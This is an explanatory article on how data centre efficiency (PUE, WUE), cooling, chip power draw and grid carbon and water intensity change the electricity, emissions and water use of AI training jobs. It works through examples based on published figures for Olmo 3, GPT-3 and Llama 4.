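# How Data Centre Efficiency, Cooling and Power Sources Change the Environmental Impact of the Same AI Workload

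## The quantities that link computing to carbon and water

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train and run most AI models in data centres. This work affects the environment mainly through the greenhouse gases that power plants emit to generate the electricity, and the water that evaporates at those plants and in the data centre's cooling system. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%.

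A training run, the long computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters, uses about the same amount of electricity at the chips wherever it takes place, but the associated carbon emissions and water use depend heavily on the site. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines a single estimate of the electricity used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the efficiency figures Microsoft publishes for its data centres in different places. Training would have consumed about 2.3 million litres of water in Ireland and 15.3 million in Washington state. These figures are hypothetical because the real location is not public, but the nearly sevenfold difference between them comes entirely from the sites.

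Calculating an AI job's carbon emissions and water use requires measuring the electricity its servers use and knowing four facts about the site: how much extra electricity the building needs, how much water its cooling uses, how much water the power plants supplying it use, and how much carbon those plants emit.

### Electricity: power, energy and the two meters

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts or kilowatts (kW). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1 kW heater uses 1 kWh in an hour. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing, and one of them, the NVIDIA H100, draws roughly 600 watts under heavy load, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). It therefore uses about 0.6 kWh in an hour, not counting the rest of the server. A million kWh make a gigawatt-hour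 (GWh), and a thousand GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh).

People often describe data centres by their power capacity, in megawatts or gigawatts. Multiplying that capacity by the hours in a year usually overstates energy use, because sites rarely draw everything their grid connection allows. Smith and colleagues put average use of the connection at around 50%, because operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Their figure of 649 TWh for 2030 is an average draw of about 74 gigawatts, which at 50% use implies 148 gigawatts of grid connections. In one of their scenarios, the AI servers are used more heavily and electricity use rises by a fifth, but capacity does not change. Carbon emissions and water use depend on the energy consumed, so kilowatt-hours are a better basis for estimating them than power capacity.

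The electricity figure also depends on where it is measured. Server electricity is what the computing equipment uses (servers, data storage and network gear). Facility electricity is everything the data centre uses, including cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and backup batteries. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), defines the boundary between computing equipment and overhead in some detail. For example, fans inside a server cabinet count as computing equipment, while a server that only controls the cooling plant counts as overhead.

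Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a facility uses over twelve months divided by the electricity its servers use. The theoretical minimum is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, fans, pumps and distribution losses take another 0.2 kWh for every kWh that reaches the servers. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the servers do, and ISO/IEC rules out using it to compare data centres because climate and equipment also affect it.

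### Water: withdrawal and consumption

Water withdrawal is the water that a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains, whether or not it goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not go back locally, mostly because it has evaporated. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and Li and colleagues put their consumption at roughly 80% of withdrawal when the water is of good quality. Power plants consume a much smaller share of what they withdraw, because many pass river water through once and return it warmer. Li and colleagues cite averages for US electricity of about 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kWh.

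A fourteenfold difference can easily cause confusion. The same paper projects that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion, and both figures describe the same activity. Withdrawal better indicates how much users compete for a source, while consumption better indicates how much water is missing downstream. The factors below measure water consumption, which is also what Li and colleagues mean by "water footprint" by default.

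Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a data centre uses on site, in litres per kWh of server electricity. The ISO/IEC standard for WUE, *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022), uses cubic metres per megawatt-hour, which gives the same number. A site that evaporates no water can have a WUE of zero. Companies can report WUE on either a withdrawal or a consumption basis, according to the 2026 analysis *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, so published values need to be interpreted with some care.

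The off-site water factor is the number of litres of water that power plants consume for each kWh of electricity they supply. ISO/IEC calls it the energy water intensity factor, which many papers shorten to EWIF. The US average is 3.1 litres per kWh.

### Carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kWh of electricity, in grams or kilograms of CO2 equivalent. "Equivalent" means that methane and other gases are counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Morrison and colleagues used 0.332 kg per kWh for a computing cluster in Texas, which they obtained from the data centre company and its electricity supplier. A company can calculate its emissions from the average mix of the local grid (location-based emissions) or from the clean-energy contracts it has signed (market-based emissions), and the two results can differ widely. The worked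 example below uses a grid average.

### Where the metrics came from

The data centre industry developed both PUE and WUE. The Green Grid, a consortium of technology companies and other organisations concerned with data centre efficiency, proposed PUE in its first white paper in February 2007. Operators adopted it widely, and the consortium built further metrics on the same pattern. *Carbon Usage Effectiveness (CUE)* (Belady, Azevedo and colleagues, 2010) introduced a metric for carbon, and *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)* (Patterson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2011) introduced one for water a few months later. Their editors and contributors worked at Microsoft, Intel, HP, Symantec and Emerson.

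The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a PUE standard in 2016. A second edition replaced it in January 2026, tightening the measurement rules and adding a version of the metric for buildings that are only partly data centres. Their WUE standard dates from 2022 and is due for revision.

The Green Grid's PUE, WUE and carbon metric all have server electricity as their denominator. Belady and colleagues chose the same denominator so that an operator who had measured server electricity for PUE could reuse the value. The shared denominator also lets anyone who knows the server electricity used by a single job multiply it by the carbon metric or WUE to get the job's carbon emissions or water use.

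### The two formulas

For carbon:

Carbon = server electricity × PUE × carbon intensity

Multiplying a job's server electricity by PUE gives its facility electricity, and multiplying that by carbon intensity gives its emissions. This is the carbon metric of Belady and colleagues applied to one job. Its simplest form assumes that the site buys all its electricity from the grid. If the site also runs its own gas turbines or diesel generators, the carbon intensity has to be an average of the grid and on-site supplies, weighted by how much electricity each provides.

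For water:

Water = server electricity × (WUE + PUE × off-site water factor)

The expression in brackets is the total water intensity, in litres per kWh of server electricity. It comes from The Green Grid's second version of WUE. Chen and Wemhoff, in *Characterizing Data Center Cooling System Water Stress in the United States*, call this version "source-based" because it includes the water used at the power plant.

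PUE multiplies only the second term. Power plants supply the whole facility, so their water use scales with facility electricity. WUE is already measured per kWh of server electricity, so multiplying it by PUE would count the overhead twice. Morrison and colleagues apply both factors to facility electricity in their water formula. This doesn't affect their result, because their data centre has a WUE of zero, but at a site with evaporative cooling and a PUE of 1.2 the same formula would overstate on-site water use by 20%.

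A reference job uses 1 GWh of server electricity, which is an average draw of about 1.4 megawatts if it runs for 30 days. The hypothetical site has a PUE of 1.2, a WUE of 0.5 litres per kWh, an off-site water factor of 3 litres per kWh and a carbon intensity of 0.4 kg per kWh.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility electricity | 1,000,000 kWh × 1.2 | 1,200,000 kWh |
| Carbon | 1,200,000 kWh × 0.4 kg/kWh | 480 tonnes |
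| On-site water | 1,000,000 kWh × 0.5 L/kWh | 0.5 million litres |
| Off-site water | 1,200,000 kWh × 3 L/kWh | 3.6 million litres |
| Total water | 0.5 million + 3.6 million | 4.1 million litres |

At this imaginary site, about seven-eighths of the water evaporates at power plants, beyond the reach of the data centre's own water meter. That share is fairly typical of published estimates. For training GPT-3, Li and colleagues start from 1,287 megawatt-hours of server electricity and use averages for Microsoft's US sites: a PUE of 1.17, a WUE of 0.55 and an off-site factor of 3.142. The formula gives a total of 5.4 million litres. The widely quoted figure of 700,000 litres is only the on-site part.

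One GWh is a realistic size for a training run, though a modest one for the largest developers. The main training of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of language models that Morrison and colleagues audited, took about 1.51 GWh of facility electricity. At their PUE of 1.2, that is 1.26 GWh of server electricity. At their site, the reference job would emit 398 tonnes of carbon and use 1.5 million litres of water, all of it at power plants. That is 17% less carbon and more than 60% less water than at the imaginary site. Both formulas are proportional to server electricity, so a job a hundred times larger has a hundred times the impact at either site, and the ratio between the sites stays the same.

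Cutting the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 lowers the carbon of the reference job from 480 to 440 tonnes and saves 0.3 litres of power-plant water per kWh of server electricity. If the operator achieved the cut by evaporating more water on site, total water consumption still falls as long as the WUE rises by less than 0.3. Whether that is a good trade also depends on where the water comes from, since the data centre may be in a much drier place than the power plant, or the reverse.

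These calculations use annual averages, but the real factors change by the hour. Li and colleagues write the full water formula as a sum over short time steps, each with its own electricity use, PUE, WUE and off-site factor. Cooling towers evaporate more water in hot, humid weather, and the off-site factor changes as power plants switch on and off. A month-long job in July can therefore use noticeably more water than an estimate based on annual averages.

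### Operation and manufacturing

Company accounts sort environmental impacts into three "scopes", and the formulas cover the first two. Scope 1 covers direct impacts, such as water that evaporates in the data centre's cooling system and exhaust from its own generators. Scope 2 covers impacts from purchased electricity, including the power plants' carbon emissions and water use. Scope 3 covers the supply chain, mainly the manufacture of chips and servers. Scopes 1 and 2 make up the operational impact, which depends on the site, while a given GPU's manufacturing impact is the same wherever it runs.

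Manufacturing is hard to measure, which is why Belady and colleagues left it out of their metric, and the best recent figures are still rough. For the whole development of Olmo 3, including experiments and failed runs, Morrison and colleagues attribute 172 of about 4,251 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 4%, to making the hardware. For water, they attribute only 40 of 15,887 cubic metres. GPU makers do not disclose the data, so Morrison and colleagues assumed values per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour), spreading the manufacturing impact over a four-year life. The water value is 0.003 litres per GPU-hour, or about 105 litres for a GPU that runs non-stop for those four years. That may well be too low. Li and colleagues think manufacturing water is probably significant, and note that Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain, although a company that sells devices is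 only loosely comparable to one that runs servers. Manufacturing's 4% share of carbon also depends on the grid. If the same work had run on electricity with a tenth of the carbon intensity, operational emissions would have fallen from 4,079 tonnes to about 408, and the 172 tonnes from manufacturing would have made up 30% of the total.

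## From GPU-hours to server electricity

The carbon and water formulas start from a job's server electricity use, which developers seldom publish. They more often report the number of operations a training run performed or the GPU-hours it took. Neither figure is enough to determine how much electricity the job used, even when comparing jobs run in the same building.

Floating-point operations (FLOP) are the individual additions and multiplications in a computation. GPU-hours, which cloud companies use for billing, measure only time, including time when a chip is reserved but idle. Converting FLOP to GPU-hours requires knowing how fast the chips worked, and converting GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours requires knowing how much power the chips and the equipment around them drew.

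### From operations to GPU-hours

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, an approximation that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, the first and longest stage, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. That makes roughly 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into time like this:

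GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical maximum, about 989 trillion for an H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into useful training operations. Ettinger and colleagues report 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes, or about 977,000 GPU-hours in total. Average utilisation was therefore about 30%.

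Other developers achieve much lower utilisation on the same chip. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on a family of Turkish legal models, gives a median of 19% to 21% on H100s. At 20%, Olmo 3's pretraining would have taken 1.5 million GPU-hours for the same number of operations. Newer chips don't necessarily achieve higher utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% in steady running on a variant of NVIDIA's B300, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and lower values for reinforcement learning.

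The peak speeds that manufacturers advertise often assume "structured sparsity", a technique that skips some of the multiplications, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this roughly doubles the figure. Using an advertised speed of this kind in the formula with a utilisation based on the ordinary "dense" speed gives about half the true GPU-hours.

### How much power the chips draw

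A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is the maximum its manufacturer specifies for sustained operation. The H100 is rated at 700 watts and draws about 100 watts when idle, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). One H100 GPU-hour can therefore use anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 kilowatt-hours, depending on what the chip is doing.

Olmo 3 shows how far apart jobs can be. Morrison and colleagues measured GPU power at intervals of less than a second, then scaled it up to cover the other equipment and the building. The models come in two sizes, and each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both versions start from a shared base model and then go through their own post-training, the later stages that shape how a model responds. All of this ran on H100s in one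 cluster, with one assumed PUE of 1.2. Dividing the published electricity by the published GPU-hours gives the following:

| Part of Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Facility kWh per GPU-hour | Server kWh per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B shared base | 1,120,912 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 7B shared base | 246,513 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| 7B Instruct post-training | 4,169 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 32B Think post-training | 96,561 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
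| 7B Think post-training | 10,046 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 32B Instruct post-training | 7,128 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Base training of the 32B model used 70% more electricity per GPU-hour than its Instruct post-training. The reference job's 1 GWh of server electricity would power about 890,000 GPU-hours of base training or 1.5 million of Instruct post-training.

Most of the spread comes from idle GPUs. Pretraining keeps them busy, and each draws 620 to 649 watts. Preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, averaged 272 to 361 watts per GPU. Reinforcement learning splits the GPUs into generators, which run the model to produce answers, and trainers, which adjust its parameters according to how well those answers scored. Olmo 3's reasoning models produced answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so the trainers were idle about three-quarters of the time and drew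 only 130 to 220 watts each, while the generators drew about 600. In the 32B Instruct model's reinforcement learning, each group used 2,853 GPU-hours, but the generators accounted for 3,575 kWh of facility electricity and the trainers for 768 kWh.

The generator figure is less certain than the others. Morrison and colleagues call it an estimate, and every generator entry in their detailed table works out at 600 watts per GPU, so they seem to have applied a single value throughout. This uncertainty affects their best-known comparison, that post-training the 32B Think model took 17 times as much electricity as post-training the Instruct version, because generators account for 87% of the Think figure. Measured in GPU-hours, post-training the Think model took 13.5 times as much.

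Newer chips have higher power ratings, and their actual draw varies even more widely. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) tested NVIDIA's B200 and B300 on several image-recognition models at the University of Chicago.

| Chip | Rated power | Measured draw |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 620–649 W (Olmo 3 pretraining) |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 580–970 W (image models) |
| B300 | 1,100 W | about 400–1,045 W (image models) |

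The highest readings came from a large transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, so language-model pretraining probably sits towards the top of these ranges. However, Zand and colleagues published no power readings for language models and sampled only one of the eight chips in each server. Chip power ratings are still rising. The B200 is rated at up to 1,200 watts in liquid-cooled systems, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the next generation, Rubin, at 2,300 watts, more than three times the H100's rating.

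Hardware that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer to do the same work. On one image model, the B300 drew 36% of its rated power because it kept pausing between small operations, and it processed 2.9 images per joule against the B200's 8.8. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, found the same pattern on a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained an image model twice, with 200 passes through the data each time, and changed only the batch size (the number of images processed before each update). With the small batch, the server drew 4.7 kW for almost 27 hours and used 123 kWh. With the large batch, it drew 6.3 kW but finished in just over five hours and used 30 kWh.

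GPU-hours are also a poor guide to electricity use when the hardware changes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 940,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 30% utilisation, and about 620,000 on B200s at 20%. If each H100 draws 620 watts and each B200 draws 950, the chips use around 580 megawatt-hours in both cases, even though the B200 run takes a third fewer GPU-hours.

### The rest of the server

GPUs sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory, storage and fans, and network switches connect the servers. Morrison and colleagues multiply GPU power by 1.74 to include all this equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, derived the factor by multiplying a server overhead of 1.53 by 1.14 for switches and other shared equipment. An H100 drawing 649 watts therefore corresponds to about 1.13 kW of server electricity. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison,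 Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of previous Olmo models, counted only the GPUs and reported its results as a lower bound.

Epoch AI derived both numbers from NVIDIA's specifications for its GB200 systems at peak load, but Olmo 3 ran on H100s. The factor still holds up well for pretraining. Eight GPUs at 649 watts each, multiplied by 1.53, give 7.9 kW per server, and Latif and colleagues measured a median of 7.92 kW while their H100 server trained a language model. The factor works less well for lightly loaded GPUs, because the rest of the server keeps drawing power while they wait. At 130 watts per GPU, the same calculation gives 1.6 kW, less than the 1.86 kW the Brookhaven server drew when completely idle. The electricity figures for reinforcement-learning trainers are therefore probably somewhat low, but trainers make up less than 1% of the total for Olmo 3's final runs.

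Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* estimates that GPUs use 50% to 60% of the electricity in very large data centres, compared with the 48% implied by the factors for Olmo 3. Using Ritchie's range would lower the Olmo 3 electricity estimates by 4% to 20%.

### Assuming the rated power

Outsiders rarely have power readings, and developers do not always keep them, so both commonly estimate electricity use by multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's rated power. Meta did this in its reports on the first three generations of Llama models, according to a 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues. It did the same for Llama 4. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which carries Meta's figures, lists 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours at 700 watts, which comes to about 5.2 GWh, excluding the building's overhead.

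This method overstates the chips' own electricity, by 8% to 13% if they draw as much power as Olmo 3's did in pretraining, but it leaves out everything else in the server, which is a larger error. At 0.99 kWh of server electricity per GPU-hour, the rate Latif and colleagues measured, the Llama 4 runs would have used about 7.3 GWh. Using the whole server's rated power of 10.2 kW instead would give 9.4 GWh. That is too high, because the Brookhaven server reached only 8.4 kW even in a stress test of its processors and GPUs together.

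Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, tested both shortcuts on nine training jobs, combining the Brookhaven data with published benchmark results from up to 64 servers. Estimates based on the chip rating were off by 27% on average and usually too low, while those based on the server rating were off by 37% and too high. The job that drew the most power averaged 76% of the server's rating. They also fitted a formula in which power rises from the idle level and flattens out as the computing load per server grows, which cut the average error to 11%. For a hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 H100s, the formula predicts 49 GWh of facility electricity, compared with 68 GWh using the server rating. The formula is a much better starting point than either rating, though it may not apply exactly to the largest commercial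 runs, which use far more chips than any in the data.

### Measuring power

A measurement has to cover the whole run or a representative stretch of it. In the 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues logged one server while it trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The GPUs drew over 600 watts (more than 85% of their rating) during training, but just over 100 watts (about 15%) whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. A single reading could therefore be wrong by a factor of six. In large clusters the chips pause together, and Meta's Llama 3 team, in a passage Willison quotes, described sudden changes of tens of megawatts across a data centre.

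Most researchers measure power with the sensor built into the GPU. Its software often returns averaged values, and NVIDIA's sensors update only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). This makes it hard to measure a computation that lasts milliseconds, but hardly affects the total for a run that lasts weeks. A sensor that consistently reads high or low affects that total more, because the error never averages out. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites an accuracy of about ±5%, or about 32 watts at pretraining load, whereas NVIDIA claims ±5 watts. Extrapolating from one server to a whole cluster, as the 2025 study did, adds further error if that server is unusual.

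Metering the supply to the server rack, as Latif and colleagues did, directly measures the electricity used by the processors, memory and fans, which makes most of the 1.74 factor unnecessary. For Olmo 3, that factor probably adds more uncertainty than the GPU sensors do.

### The full account for Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues estimate that developing the whole Olmo 3 family took about 12.3 GWh of facility electricity, which at their PUE is 10.2 GWh of server electricity. They published emissions for each part of the work, and dividing those by their carbon intensity recovers the electricity:

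| Activity | Chip-hours | Facility electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million (H100) | 1.95 GWh |
| Development | 6.85 million (H100) | 8.30 GWh |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million (half an MI250X) | 2.03 GWh |

The data generation ran on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD's MI250X chips. Each MI250X contains two separate processors, and Morrison and colleagues count each one as a GPU, with an average draw of 200 watts against about 600 for an H100 on equivalent work. An H100 GPU-hour therefore uses about three times as much electricity as a Frontier GPU-hour, and the amount of computing done in each also differs, so their sum has no clear meaning. Morrison and colleagues warn that the two are not comparable, but their summary table gives a combined total of 13.2 million. *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*, a news summary of the research, uses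 this total to attribute 36.9% of GPU-hours to data generation. Data generation's share of the electricity is about 17%, though this is approximate because the calculation applies the Texas cluster's site factors to Frontier, which is in Tennessee.

Excluding data generation, development (the work before the final runs) took 82.2% of Olmo 3's training-related GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy. Its share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs are so large. In every later stage it exceeded 91%. Each added stage has its own data and settings to test, so a longer training process requires more experiments. Counting only the final runs would miss about four-fifths of the training electricity, and more once data generation is included.

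Morrison and colleagues compare the 82.2% with roughly 50% in their 2025 study, but the two percentages have different bases. In the earlier study, development used 459 megawatt-hours, which is about 50% of the 913 used by the final runs but about a third of the combined total. As a share of total electricity, development therefore rose from about a third to about four-fifths, a steeper increase than the 2026 paper describes.

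Company finances show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. These are shares of spending, and they include research on models that the companies never released. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so a dollar of experimentation probably buys less computing, and perhaps less electricity, than a dollar of final training. For Olmo 3 the difference in electricity was small, at about 1.21 kWh per GPU-hour in development and 1.31 in the final runs.

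## Power usage effectiveness: electricity used beyond the servers

Servers need cooling and a steady power supply, and both use electricity. Multiplying a job's server electricity by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the total including this overhead. PUE is below 1.1 at the most efficient large sites and above 2 at some small ones.

### What makes up the overhead

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and removing the heat usually accounts for most of the overhead. In a conventional system, a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) cools water, pumps move the water around the building, and fans blow air over the cold pipes and through the server rooms. Losses in power conversion make up most of the remaining overhead. Transformers lower the voltage of the grid supply, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries to keep the servers running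 through short power cuts. Each stage loses a small percentage of the electricity as heat, which the cooling system may also have to remove. Lighting, offices and security systems use very little.

In this hypothetical example, the servers at each of two sites draw a steady 10 megawatts (MW). One site runs chillers all year, while the other is in a cooler climate and relies mostly on outside air.

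| Use | Chillers all year | Mostly outside air |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 2.0 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Fans and pumps | 1.1 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Power conversion losses | 0.8 MW | 0.35 MW |
| Lighting and other uses | 0.1 MW | 0.05 MW |
| Total overhead | 4.0 MW | 1.0 MW |
| PUE | 1.40 | 1.10 |

Over a year, the servers use 87.6 GWh at either site, but the first site uses 122.6 GWh in total and the second uses 96.4 GWh. Nearly two-thirds of this difference comes from switching off the second site's chillers for most of the year. A chiller that moves five units of heat per unit of electricity needs 2 MW to remove the 10 MW of heat from the servers.

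### Where the meters sit

The facility meter goes where electricity enters the site. The 2016 edition of the ISO/IEC standard defined three places for the meter that measures server electricity: the output of the UPS, the output of the units that distribute power to the server cabinets, and the power inputs of the servers. Any loss after this meter counts as server electricity, so metering further upstream gives a lower PUE.

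If the site with chillers loses 0.3 MW between the UPS and the servers, its PUE is 1.40 when metered at the servers and 1.36 (14 ÷ 10.3) when metered at the UPS, though its total electricity use is the same. A difference of a few hundredths between two operators' PUEs may therefore be uninformative unless both publish where they measure.

### Weather, partial load and design values

PUE covers a full year because the ratio changes with the weather. A site might have a PUE of 1.2 for eight cool months and 1.5 for four hot ones. If the servers run steadily, the annual figure is 1.30. A January reading would make the site look more efficient than it is over the year, and a month-long training run in July would use 15% more facility electricity than an estimate based on the annual figure. If the server load varies, the operator should divide the year's total facility electricity by the year's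 total server electricity, because averaging the twelve monthly PUEs would give a quiet month as much weight as a busy one.

Developers of new data centres often quote a design PUE, which engineers calculate before the site opens, usually for a full building. Real sites take time to fill, and some of the overhead hardly changes with the server load. Transformers have losses whenever they are switched on, and lights and some pumps run regardless. A simple model is:

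PUE = 1 + variable overhead per unit of server load + fixed overhead ÷ server load

If 1.5 MW of the chiller site's overhead is fixed and the other 2.5 MW varies with server load, at 0.25 MW per megawatt, the PUE is 1.40 at the full 10 MW, 1.55 at 5 MW and 2.00 at 2 MW. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (Heatubun, Dragan and colleagues, 2025) describes extreme cases of this effect in the figures that European operators reported. Some very high values probably came from sites that had been open for only a few months, with the cooling running and the batteries charging but hardly any servers installed.

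Partial load also affects how much overhead to attribute to a single job. In this model, an extra job at a half-empty site with a PUE of 1.55 adds only 0.25 kWh of overhead per kWh of server electricity, because the site uses the fixed overhead whether or not the job runs. The annual PUE is the right multiplier for dividing a site's total consumption among its users, but 1.25 would be more accurate when deciding whether to run one more job there.

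### Current values

Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a fleet average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, among the lowest that a large operator has published. Google's average was 1.21 in 2008 and 1.10 in 2021. Microsoft's US average was 1.17 in the figures that Li and colleagues used for GPT-3, and OVHcloud, a French hosting company, reported 1.29 for 2023. Among the 13 large operators that publish both PUE and WUE, Meta has the best combined result and Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes second, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which AWS funded. Companies like these choose their own servers and can design the cooling and the building around them.

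The wider industry is less efficient. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, has collected PUE figures from operators since 2007. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 from 644 responses. The average was 2.50 in 2007 and 1.65 in 2014, so the overhead per kWh of server electricity fell by more than half in seven years and by only a fifth in the next twelve. The early gains came from cheap measures such as running server rooms warmer, separating hot air from cold and improving the controls. Since then, progress has come mostly from new buildings, while old ones stay open because demand is high. More than a quarter of respondents work in data centres over 15 years old.

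The survey average counts every site equally. Large sites tend to have lower PUEs, so weighting sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The weighted average has also improved faster than the unweighted one since at least 2024, and it better represents the sites where most computing takes place.

EU law requires most data centres with at least 500 kW of computing capacity to report their energy use. Heatubun and colleagues analysed the first round of reports and found an average PUE, weighted by electricity use, of 1.36.

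| EU sites by computing capacity | Average PUE |
|---|---|
| 500 kW to 1 MW | 1.64 |
| 1 to 2 MW | 1.55 |
| 2 to 10 MW | 1.47 |
| Above 10 MW | 1.21 |

Heatubun and colleagues attribute the trend mainly to large sites being newer and more professionally managed, and to economies of scale. Ownership also affects PUE. Colocation sites, which rent space to customers who bring their own servers, averaged 1.43, compared with 1.31 for sites that companies run for themselves. A colocation operator can't control how heavily its customers use their servers, and often has to cool the whole building to suit the most demanding customer.

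These figures are useful but patchy. Only 770 sites reported, about 35% of the estimated total, and 335 of them were in Germany. Six countries supplied no usable data. Heatubun and colleagues flagged 94 of the PUE values as potentially unreliable, and the figure for the largest sites is based on about 50 data centres.

The EU average is weighted by each site's electricity use, including overhead, so sites with a large overhead count for more. This probably makes the average slightly too high for converting server electricity into facility electricity. In the same data, the average site used 19.8 GWh in total and 15.5 GWh for its servers, a ratio of 1.28, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same sites.

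Google's advantage over the industry also depends on which average is used. Google advertises 83% less overhead than the industry, comparing its 0.09 kWh per kWh of server electricity with the 0.54 kWh implied by Uptime's 2025 average of 1.54. This means Google uses 29% less electricity in total for the same server electricity. Against the capacity-weighted average of 1.36, it has 75% less overhead and uses 20% less electricity in total.

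### What a lower PUE saves

The reference job from the first section uses 1 GWh of server electricity. Moving it from a site with a PUE of 1.5 to one with a PUE of 1.1 cuts its facility electricity from 1.5 GWh to 1.1 GWh, a saving of 27%. At 0.4 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, emissions fall from 600 tonnes to 440. Operators like to quote the 80% fall in overhead, but total electricity falls by a smaller percentage because the servers still use 1 GWh.

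Once a facility reaches a PUE of 1.1, little remains to gain. Going from 1.1 to 1.05 would save 4.5% of its electricity, and removing the overhead altogether would save 9%. Google, at 1.09, could save at most about 8% by improving its PUE further.

Making the computing more efficient can easily save more electricity than reducing a data centre's overhead. Training runs on H100s often achieve 20% to 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Raising that from 30% to 33% would cut the GPU-hours by 9%, and the electricity by about as much if the chips drew the same power. Eliminating all cooling and power losses at a site with a PUE of 1.1 would also save about 9%.

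### What PUE leaves out

PUE counts all server electricity as useful, whether the server is idle or busy and whether its chips are efficient or not. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the EU's draft data centre label for also omitting these differences.

PUE also doesn't account for where the electricity comes from. A site running on coal can emit many times more carbon than one running on hydropower, even if both have a PUE of 1.1. PUE excludes water use too, and a site can lower its PUE by evaporating more water for cooling. Nor does PUE reflect a site's size, so a 1 MW site and a 1,000 MW site can have the same value.

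PUE can rise even when a site uses less electricity. Suppose a data centre's servers use 100 units of electricity, including 10 for their internal fans, and the overhead is another 30. The operator switches to liquid cooling, which carries heat directly away from the chips, and removes the fans. The servers' electricity use falls by 10%, to 90 units, but the overhead falls by a smaller percentage, so PUE rises.

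| | Air cooling | Liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronics | 90 | 90 |
| Server fans | 10 | 0 |
| Overhead | 30 | 28 |
| Facility electricity | 130 | 118 |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.31 |

The site does the same computing with 9% less electricity, yet its PUE gets worse. The server fans counted as server electricity, so removing them cuts server electricity, the denominator of PUE, by 10%, while the overhead falls by only 7%. From July 2030, Germany will require data centres that opened before July 2026 to have a PUE of 1.3 or lower, according to Heatubun and colleagues. If this rule applied to the site, the air-cooled version would comply but the more efficient version would not.

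PUE can also improve while total electricity use rises, as when an operator lets the server rooms run warmer. If the chillers then use 3 units less but the server fans speed up and use 4 units more, the air-cooled site's total rises from 130 to 131 and its PUE improves to 1.26.

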